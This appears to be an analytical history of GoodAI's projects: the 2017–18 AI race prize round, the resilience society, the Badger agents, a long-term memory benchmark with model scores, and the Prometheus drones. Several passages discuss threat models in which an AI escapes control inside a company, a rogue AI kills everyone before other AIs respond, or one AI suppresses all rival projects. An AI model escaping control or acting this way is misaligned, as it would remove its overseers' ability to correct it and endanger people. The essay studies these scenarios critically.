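A reader of *Avoiding AI Races Through Self-Regulation*, Worley's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the most serious objection, asking how a voluntary body could stop one organisation in ten from staying out and racing ahead. Staying out may even improve that organisation's chances of finishing first, because the members have accepted restrictions. Worley replied that members could share trade secrets, press for legal penalties against outsiders, or act as a cartel and lock them out of the market. These measures could deter a company that needs its competitors' ideas or customers. They would have little effect on a military project, or on a company that expects general AI to give it a lead nobody can challenge, which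 are the developers the body would most need to stop.

### Solutions for every AI on Earth

Turchin and Denkenberger began with a similar worry, that a method for making one AI safe doesn't protect people from another AI that somebody else may build without it. They call such methods local. *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* collects global solutions, which would protect people from any AI on Earth, and sorts them into four classes.

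The first is to have no advanced AI. Governments could ban it or restrict a scarce input, such as new chips, which came from only about 200 factories. But the world may already have enough computers, and enforcing a ban would require something close to a world government. Turchin and Denkenberger reject this class as "immoral and ineffective".

The second is for one AI to prevent all others. If an American system stopped a Chinese project, this would be an act of war under international law, and a rival might launch a nuclear strike to prevent anyone from creating such a system. A gentler version is the "AI Nanny" proposed by the researcher Ben Goertzel. It would be somewhat more intelligent than a person and would keep the world under surveillance while people worked out how to build a more powerful AI safely. Turchin and Denkenberger thought that it would probably require a united world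 government, and that the opportunity for one international project was probably lost because many large companies had started their own projects.

In the third class, many AIs keep one another in check, as the immune system stops a cell from growing into a cancer. The fourth puts humans inside the AI, for example by connecting brains to computers or copying a human mind into one, so that no separate machine has goals that could conflict with ours. The technology for copying minds did not exist.

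They concluded that the most plausible path to a mild form of superintelligence was gradual progress at several large companies, with Google well ahead. Apart from Google's lead, this fairly describes the close race in 2026. This path also has the least built-in protection. They named two remaining dangers: an AI that escapes control inside one of these companies, and a cold or hot war between countries that have built AI into their defences.

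The many-AI solution assumes that the AIs will find it worthwhile to cooperate and that together they can outwit any rogue. But a rogue may need to succeed only once. Turchin and Denkenberger mention an AI that kills everybody with a biological weapon or a very large nuclear bomb before the others can respond. They answer that many AIs could "probably" watch one another closely enough, but offer little support for this beyond a comparison with the immune system, which sometimes fails to stop cancer. A group of AIs that polices its own members also has no reason to protect humans unless enough of them already care about humans, which brings back the local problem.

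One of their smaller ideas has better incentives. A company that knew how to control an AI could sell the method, and even a selfish developer would want to buy it, because a developer who loses control of an AI is in danger too. But Turchin and Denkenberger noted that the buyer could then give the AI selfish goals. A solution to the first of GoodAI's harms might therefore make the second more likely.

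### Judging ideas without testing them

The scores could show how promising five people found a proposal, but not whether it would work. For example, the acceptance score could reflect public pledges, which are easy to make but hard to get people to keep. Rosa had asked before the round how to make a winner honour earlier agreements, but none of the criteria dealt specifically with that. Novelty was also an odd criterion. An inspection scheme copied from nuclear treaties would lose points because states have already tried it, even though that might make it more credible.

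These are reasonable compromises for a round that Rosa described as meant to collect as many different ideas as possible. The judges decided that no entry was a complete and robust solution. Rosa wrote that the next round would probably use concrete performance indicators and test how robust the solutions were.

That round does not seem to have taken place, as GoodAI's *Round results* covers only the first two. The tests could have been as simple as asking every finalist what would happen if one developer in ten refused to join, or if a government underestimated the harm by a fifth. The first question would have exposed a weakness in Worley's proposal, and the second a weakness in Aldana's.

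GoodAI continued the discussion instead. Five of the prize winners came to the Human-Level AI Conference in Prague that August and joined a session with people from the United Nations, Nvidia and DARPA, the American military research agency. Yampolskiy invited the winners to write for a special issue of the journal *Big Data and Cognitive Computing*. In February 2019 the journal published *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019), a later version of one of the prize entries.

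Olga Afanasjeva, who directed the Challenge, and Yampolskiy also contributed to a white paper from a 2018 meeting of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit focused on new technologies. In the paper, *Artificial General Intelligence*, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues recommended early cooperation on low-stakes matters, as GoodAI had done after its Prague workshop. They left for further research how to motivate developers who want general AI for different reasons, and GoodAI had offered $15,000 for answers to much the same question.

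### From sharing the benefits to resilience

The round produced less work on the second harm. Aldana's agreement divides the benefits between two governments, and Worley's tie divides a market between two companies, but neither Aldana nor Worley explains how anyone else would get a share.

On 22 May 2024, GoodAI published *Society for Resilient Civilization*, a manifesto proposing a society that anyone could join. The society's first objective was to prevent a few organisations from monopolising AI for selfish ends. GoodAI wanted important AI projects, both public and private, to have "independent controlling mechanisms". Members would support open-source work, plan for the loss of jobs, and work on their own characters with the help of Stoicism and virtue ethics. GoodAI offered technological optimism as an antidote to "AI doomism", by which it meant alarmist accounts of where AI is heading.

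The manifesto marks a change of method. In 2017 and 2018 GoodAI had drawn roadmaps of possible futures. Now it argued, paraphrasing the AI researcher François Chollet, that in a complex world people should rely on values and principles rather than predictions. (The subject of the society's first workshop was nevertheless to be a roadmap.)

Three weeks later, GoodAI's *What Makes A Resilient Civilization?* (2024) compared civilisation to a computer program with a "stable" branch and "experimental" branches for trying out new policies. It did not say who would live in the experimental branches. The manifesto had made developing measures of resilience one of the society's first tasks, and the new post offered some questions, such as how well a policy prepares society for future challenges. These are worth asking, but two people could give opposite answers about the same policy and have no way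 to settle who is right.

GoodAI also wrote that banning, over-regulating or limiting AI was not a sustainable strategy, and that people should put their effort into building beneficial AI. The company already disliked alarm when Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership announced the prize round, but they had also wanted to discuss the advantages and limits of regulation, self-regulation and structured incentives. The 2024 position is harder to reconcile with the aim of preventing monopoly, because an independent body can't stop a company from monopolising its AI without the power to limit what the company does with it. GoodAI did not say who would appoint the controllers, what powers they would have or how large a share of the market counts as a monopoly.

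The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) makes a more definite proposal. It recommends that countries that might otherwise depend on the two leading powers build advanced AI together, with the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. Joining would serve these countries' own interests, since they would keep their sovereignty and gain influence over the rules for AI. But the project would also add a competitor to the race, which usually increases the risk of disaster in the earlier Oxford model. GoodAI's two posts do not discuss this conflict between spreading control of AI and keeping it safe.

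By October 2024 the society had a website and had held its first public meeting at GoodAI's Prague office, where Rosa and Sára Polak spoke about whether AI could shape future models of government, according to GoodAI's *Civilisational Resilience* (2024). GoodAI's interest in individual character has some support in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change*, where many of the experts want people to have a firmer sense of purpose and more contact in person. But they want institutions to lead the change, and personal integrity alone seems unlikely to protect anyone from a monopolist.

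### People, jobs and AI persons

In *Authenticity Economy*, Afanasjeva (2025), now an adviser to GoodAI, considers what people would do once AI had taken their jobs. She accepts that AI and robots could arguably do all jobs better and more efficiently, but she thinks one part of the economy will survive, in which people buy things for the story, the meaning or the person behind them and care less about how well a product performs. AI would help this part of the economy by making it cheap to turn an idea into a product, but would harm it by flooding the market with copies. She suggests that people who want to stay relevant should become the kind of person others want to spend time with.

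People will plausibly go on paying for human company and for work by someone they admire, but the idea is an incomplete answer to the second harm. Customers need money, and if AI does nearly all other work, most of the income may go to whoever owns the AI. Afanasjeva does not say how large this part of the economy could be or where its customers would get their income. A market in personality might also reward a few charming people very well and leave the rest with little. There is also something uncomfortable about being kind to stay employable, particularly in an economy that is supposed to value authenticity.

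On 14 August 2026 GoodAI published "The Society of AI Persons" under the heading of AI policy and society. GoodAI's one-line summary is that the path to a resilient civilisation "leads through co-evolution of humans and AIs". The prize round had treated AI as something people might lose control of or refuse to share. The title and summary of the 2026 post present AIs as members of a society who develop alongside humans, which somewhat resembles Turchin and Denkenberger's fourth class. Co-evolution does not by itself determine who owns the AIs, and an AI person owned by a company could increase that company's power.

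The question had become more urgent by September. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a test for it. If they are right, a private company already owns the technology whose benefits GoodAI wanted most people to share, and it is too late to agree on terms for sharing them before anyone knows who will win the race.

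## From learning agents to language models and drones, 2019 to 2026

While GoodAI was debating the race, its researchers continued to look for an agent that could keep learning after training. *BADGER* (Rosa, Afanasjeva and colleagues, 2019) presents their design, Badger, which consists of many small units called experts. All the experts follow the same rule, typically a neural network, but each has its own memory. At every step, the rule uses an expert's memory and incoming messages to determine what the expert will remember and what it will send to the others.

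The agent develops in two stages:

1. In the outer loop, developers run the agent on many tasks and adjust the rule so that the agent adapts to new tasks faster.
2. In the inner loop, which is the agent's working life, the rule no longer changes. The agent meets an unfamiliar task, and its experts exchange messages and update their memories until they find a way to solve it.

Anything the agent learns in the inner loop must therefore be in its memories and messages. An ordinary neural network learns by changing the strengths of its connections, and usually stops learning when its developers stop training it. GoodAI intended Badger's rule to be a general method of learning, and hoped that suitable training tasks would produce gradual learning, the aim of its 2016 framework. Developers could also enlarge an agent by copying experts, without retraining the rule.

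Because the experts share one rule, they will always behave identically if they start with the same memory and receive the same input. To prevent this, GoodAI tried giving them random starting memories, different inputs or identifying labels.

### The guessing game

In the main experiment, an agent with three experts had to find three hidden numbers. After each guess, only one expert received an error signal showing how close the guess was. That expert had to tell the others whether the last change had reduced the error, and they had to use its message to choose the next guess.

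The outer loop found different strategies depending on what it rewarded. When only the guess at step 20 counted, the agent's output swung back and forth before hitting the target at the last step. When speed counted, the output moved towards the target as fast as possible and stayed there. Nobody had programmed either strategy, so the results are fair evidence that a fixed rule can produce a simple kind of learning.

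A second version could handle a varying number of outputs. Rosa and colleagues trained it on problems with three to six hidden numbers and tested it on up to ten. It became less accurate beyond six, but even at ten it did better than an agent that gave the same average value for every number.

Training it was difficult. The agent needed labels on the outputs to send each value to the right place, and GoodAI had to keep those labels fixed for a while before varying them. Without this stage, the agent never learned to tell the outputs apart and gave the average for all of them. If the stage was too short, training could get stuck at a solution somewhat better than averaging. GoodAI had struggled to find the right order of lessons for its 2017 competition, and it still had to find one by hand for a number-guessing game.

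### The hope of self-improvement

Rosa and colleagues thought Badger might eventually be capable of recursive self-improvement. The experts share a small rule, but their combined memory can grow as developers add more experts. The experts could use this memory to store new strategies, perhaps including better ways to learn. If the outer loop rewarded agents that became faster at adapting, the experts might organise themselves to improve their own methods.

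None of the experiments showed recursive self-improvement. Rosa and colleagues listed evidence of it, and of gradual learning, among their next steps. They wrote that their trained rules were "most likely coding very task-specific properties" and would not scale beyond the training tasks. They also warned that the search for a good rule might never succeed.

Another problem was that the outer loop could multiply the computing needed by 100 to 1,000. They argued that using 1,000 times the computing once would be worthwhile if it made everyone's later training 5% faster. That is right if enough people benefit, but it would take about 20,000 later training runs of the same size to recover the extra computing. The rule would have to be useful for nearly all of them, and the experiments had failed to show that it was general.

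### Memory for language models

By August 2023 GoodAI was working on language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses actions towards a goal and other software carries them out. As in Badger, the model's connections normally stay fixed during use, so the agent can learn from experience only through the text in the model's input and whatever other software stores. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Once a conversation is longer than the window, the model loses the earlier part unless the agent has a long-term memory (LTM), the ability to recall and use information from much earlier interactions.

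GoodAI built a benchmark for this ability, mainly to measure its own progress towards agents that learn throughout their lives. *Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark and reports tests of the leading models of the time, all of which newer models have since replaced.

The benchmark has 11 scenarios. In one, the user adds and removes items on a shopping list and later asks what is on it. In another, three people send cryptic messages about the time, the place and what to bring to a secret meeting, and the agent has to put them together. Others require the agent to recall a joke from a certain number of hours ago, or to add a quotation to a specified later reply.

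Each scenario occurs three times, and all 33 tests take place in one conversation. The software interleaves them, so a message about the shopping list may come between two parts of the spy story, and it fills the gaps with trivia questions. It can space out the messages of each test so that the agent has to remember information across 2,000 to 500,000 tokens. Each scenario is worth one point, for a maximum of 11.

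GoodAI also built a memory system to add to existing models. It searches a database for relevant passages from earlier in the conversation and keeps a notepad that is always in the model's context. This let a model work with a context window of 16,000 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Context window | Isolated tests | 120,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8,000 | 8.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
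| Llama 3 70B with memory | 8,000 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 200,000 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus with memory | 16,384 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

Llama's collapse is mostly to be expected from its short context window, but length was not the only difficulty. Its score had already fallen to 1.9 out of 10 when all the information for a test was within 2,000 tokens (GoodAI left out one scenario at this length). Switching between tasks was enough to confuse it. With memory it scored 6.9, which somewhat supports the suggestion by Castillo-Bolado and colleagues that memory helps a model focus.

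They also claimed that models with short context windows and added memory "perform as well as or better than those with larger contexts". The scores don't support this as a general claim. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole conversation, scored 6.1 at 500,000 tokens, while the best agent with memory scored 4.9. The best model without added memory also beat the best agent with it at each shorter length.

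At 120,000 tokens, well within its context window, Claude 3 Opus scored 7.4 without the added memory and 5.7 with it. At 200,000 tokens, the limit of its window, the version with memory scored higher. An agent that retrieves a few passages may miss something it needs, so memory is useful mainly when the text would otherwise be lost altogether.

These comparisons are imprecise. The standard deviations at 500,000 tokens were 1.3 for Gemini and 1.0 for the best memory agent, about as large as the gap between their scores. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues acknowledged that three repetitions were "not very reliable", but the experiments had already cost about $7,200 and taken 142 hours. Their automatic grader also made mistakes. In the restaurant scenario, for example, it confused dishes the customer discussed with dishes the customer ordered.

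### What later benchmarks found

Later research has found elaborate memory systems less accurate than giving the model the whole conversation, when it fits in the context window. In *Beyond the Context Window*, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) compared GPT-5-mini reading the full history with the same model reading facts that a memory system had extracted. On LongMemEval, a benchmark with conversations of about 100,000 tokens, the model answered 82.4% of questions correctly with the full history and 49.0% with the extracted facts. The memory system had reduced each conversation to about 2,900 tokens, which inevitably lost details. It used a smaller model to extract the facts, so a better one might have lost less. At this conversation length, the memory system became cheaper after about ten questions, because the model no longer had to read the whole history each time.

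A weaker model may do badly with the full history. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small open model scored only 22.2% on LongMemEval when given the full history. The best of six memory systems raised this to 64.0%, but searching the original conversation and giving the model the ten most relevant messages raised it to 78.0%. Some memory systems had discarded the information they needed, and others had kept it but failed to find it. A few did better on particular kinds of question, but none had a consistent advantage, and building the memory could take hours for one conversation.

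This result is rather favourable to GoodAI's 2024 design, which also relied on searching past conversation. The design added a notepad, but GoodAI's headline scores don't show how much the notepad contributed.

Better models gain less from memory systems. *Twists and Turns* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests memory of long projects in which people try ideas, abandon them and sometimes return to them. GPT-6 Luna scored 59.0% with the whole dialogue in its prompt and 64.0% with the best memory system, which used about 20% more tokens per question. The dialogues averaged 88,000 tokens, so they fit in the model's prompt without a memory system.

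Very long conversations are a stronger case for memory. In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) created conversations of up to 10 million tokens, more than any model they tested could take in. At one million tokens, GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.19 out of 1 when given as much of the conversation as it could read, 0.30 with plain search and 0.34 with a more elaborate memory, so most of the improvement came from search alone. No combination of model and memory scored above 0.06 at noticing when a user had contradicted an earlier statement. A year later, Dai and colleagues' system reached 0.22 on a shorter version of the benchmark, which is still poor for an ability that any agent needs if it is to learn over a long life.

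### AI People

GoodAI also used language models in a game. In *AI People*, Rosa (2024) announced a sandbox game in which players create scenarios for characters that talk and interact with one another, their surroundings and the player. He hoped it would start a new genre, as he believed *Space Engineers* had done. At first the characters' models ran in the cloud, and players paid credits to use them. An update described in GoodAI's *We are pioneering gaming AI* let the whole game run offline on a player's computer.

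The game did not stay open for long. GoodAI's *AI People* (2025) announced that the game would close indefinitely on 30 April 2025 and offered players refunds. The company wanted to make it more engaging and meaningful, which suggests that clever characters had not been enough. The game was still in closed development in June 2026, according to GoodAI's *AI in Games*. One research question GoodAI listed for it was how an agent can make plans it is able to carry out, which matters more when the agent is flying a drone.

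### How a language model flies a drone

GoodAI had been working on drones since at least 2023, when it taught a language-model agent to control one. In December 2024, South Africa's aviation authority approved GoodAI's Groundstation software for remote drone operations. The aim of the next project, Prometheus, was a swarm of drones that could work inside buildings without a pilot, GPS or radio signal. In November, Rosa (2025) reported in *Prometheus* that four engineers had built two prototype drones and a charging dock in four months.

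When a reader asked how a model that works with text could fly anything, Rosa explained the division of labour:

1. A person gives the drone a goal, such as searching the second floor for people.
2. The drone's software turns what its camera sees into a written description and sends it to the language model with the goal.
3. The model replies with a command, such as `take_off()`, `move_to(x,y,z)`, `rotate(90)` or `land()`.
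4. A separate controller on the drone carries out the command.

The language model never controls the motors. Other software maps the surroundings, locates the drone on the map and avoids obstacles. This is a sensible precaution, because a bad command need not cause a crash, but it doesn't protect against bad judgement. If the model wrongly concludes that a room is empty, the controller will still avoid obstacles, but the drone will fly past the person inside.

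Another reader noticed that the 2025 prototype ran its language model in the cloud and asked how it could work without a signal. Rosa replied that GoodAI was trying to put a smaller model on the drone. Without an onboard model, a drone that lost its connection would lose the part of the system that decides what to do next.

It is doubtful that the next version solved this. GoodAI (2026) announced on 16 June that its V2 prototype could fly, explore and scan with "no signal required", but did not say where the language model ran. In July, GoodAI's product page, *Prometheus*, was inconsistent on this point. According to its introduction, each drone ran a model on board, but according to its development plan, a cloud model controlled the working prototype and onboard language models would come in the third and last phase. The development plan may have been out of date. Alternatively, V2 may need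 no signal because it runs mapping and navigation on board and can explore without a language model. The announcement would then be accurate, but the drone could not yet reason about a spoken request in a building without a signal.

### The tests and the company

The two tests GoodAI published in April 2026 are consistent with this second explanation. In the first, which GoodAI (2026) described on 2 April, engineers scanned their offices with a laser sensor on a drone and turned the scan into a simulation. A simulated drone then built a map, planned a long route through it and adjusted its path to avoid obstacles.

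The second test involved a real drone. GoodAI's *Prometheus* (2026) reported on 7 April that the drone had flown into a building through a window, passed through smoke and narrow corridors, and come out again without GPS or a pilot. A person directed it with a few mouse clicks. The navigation is impressive, but neither account describes the language model playing a part in it. GoodAI did not publish the number of attempts or failures, although its product page promised to share performance figures and failure modes. A fire brigade would want to know how often the drone gets stuck, especially since GoodAI listed glass, reflective surfaces and heavy smoke as unsolved problems.

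According to the product page, GoodAI had coordinated several drones only in simulation, and the film of a swarm helping firefighters was an AI-generated concept video.

GoodAI planned to turn the project into a company, GoodAI Swarm Robotics. In November 2025 Rosa was looking for a founding chief executive to raise money and run trials with customers. The company would sell complete systems of drones and docks, and might license its software to other manufacturers. By June 2026 GoodAI was seeking fire brigades, industrial inspectors, construction firms and security operators for trials. It also hoped the drones would eventually work in the deep ocean and in space.

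The uses Rosa listed in his 2025 announcement already included defence and logistics in places where an enemy jams radio signals, and GoodAI calls the technology "dual-use by design" on its product page. The company intended to begin with civilian work but was open to military uses that fitted "European security and democratic values", and it invited investment from defence funds. It did not propose arming the drones, but it did not rule that out.

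GoodAI says people remain in command because they set the drones' goals and limits. That is reasonable for an inspection with a working radio link. The drones appeal to armies because they can work without a link, but then a commander who learns that an order was mistaken can't withdraw it until the drone comes back, which weakens GoodAI's assurance.

The company justified building them in Europe by writing that "this technology will exist, and the question is who builds it and where". If the technology will exist anyway, a developer who holds back achieves little. But any competitor in a race can make the same argument, including those GoodAI had hoped in 2017 to persuade to cooperate.
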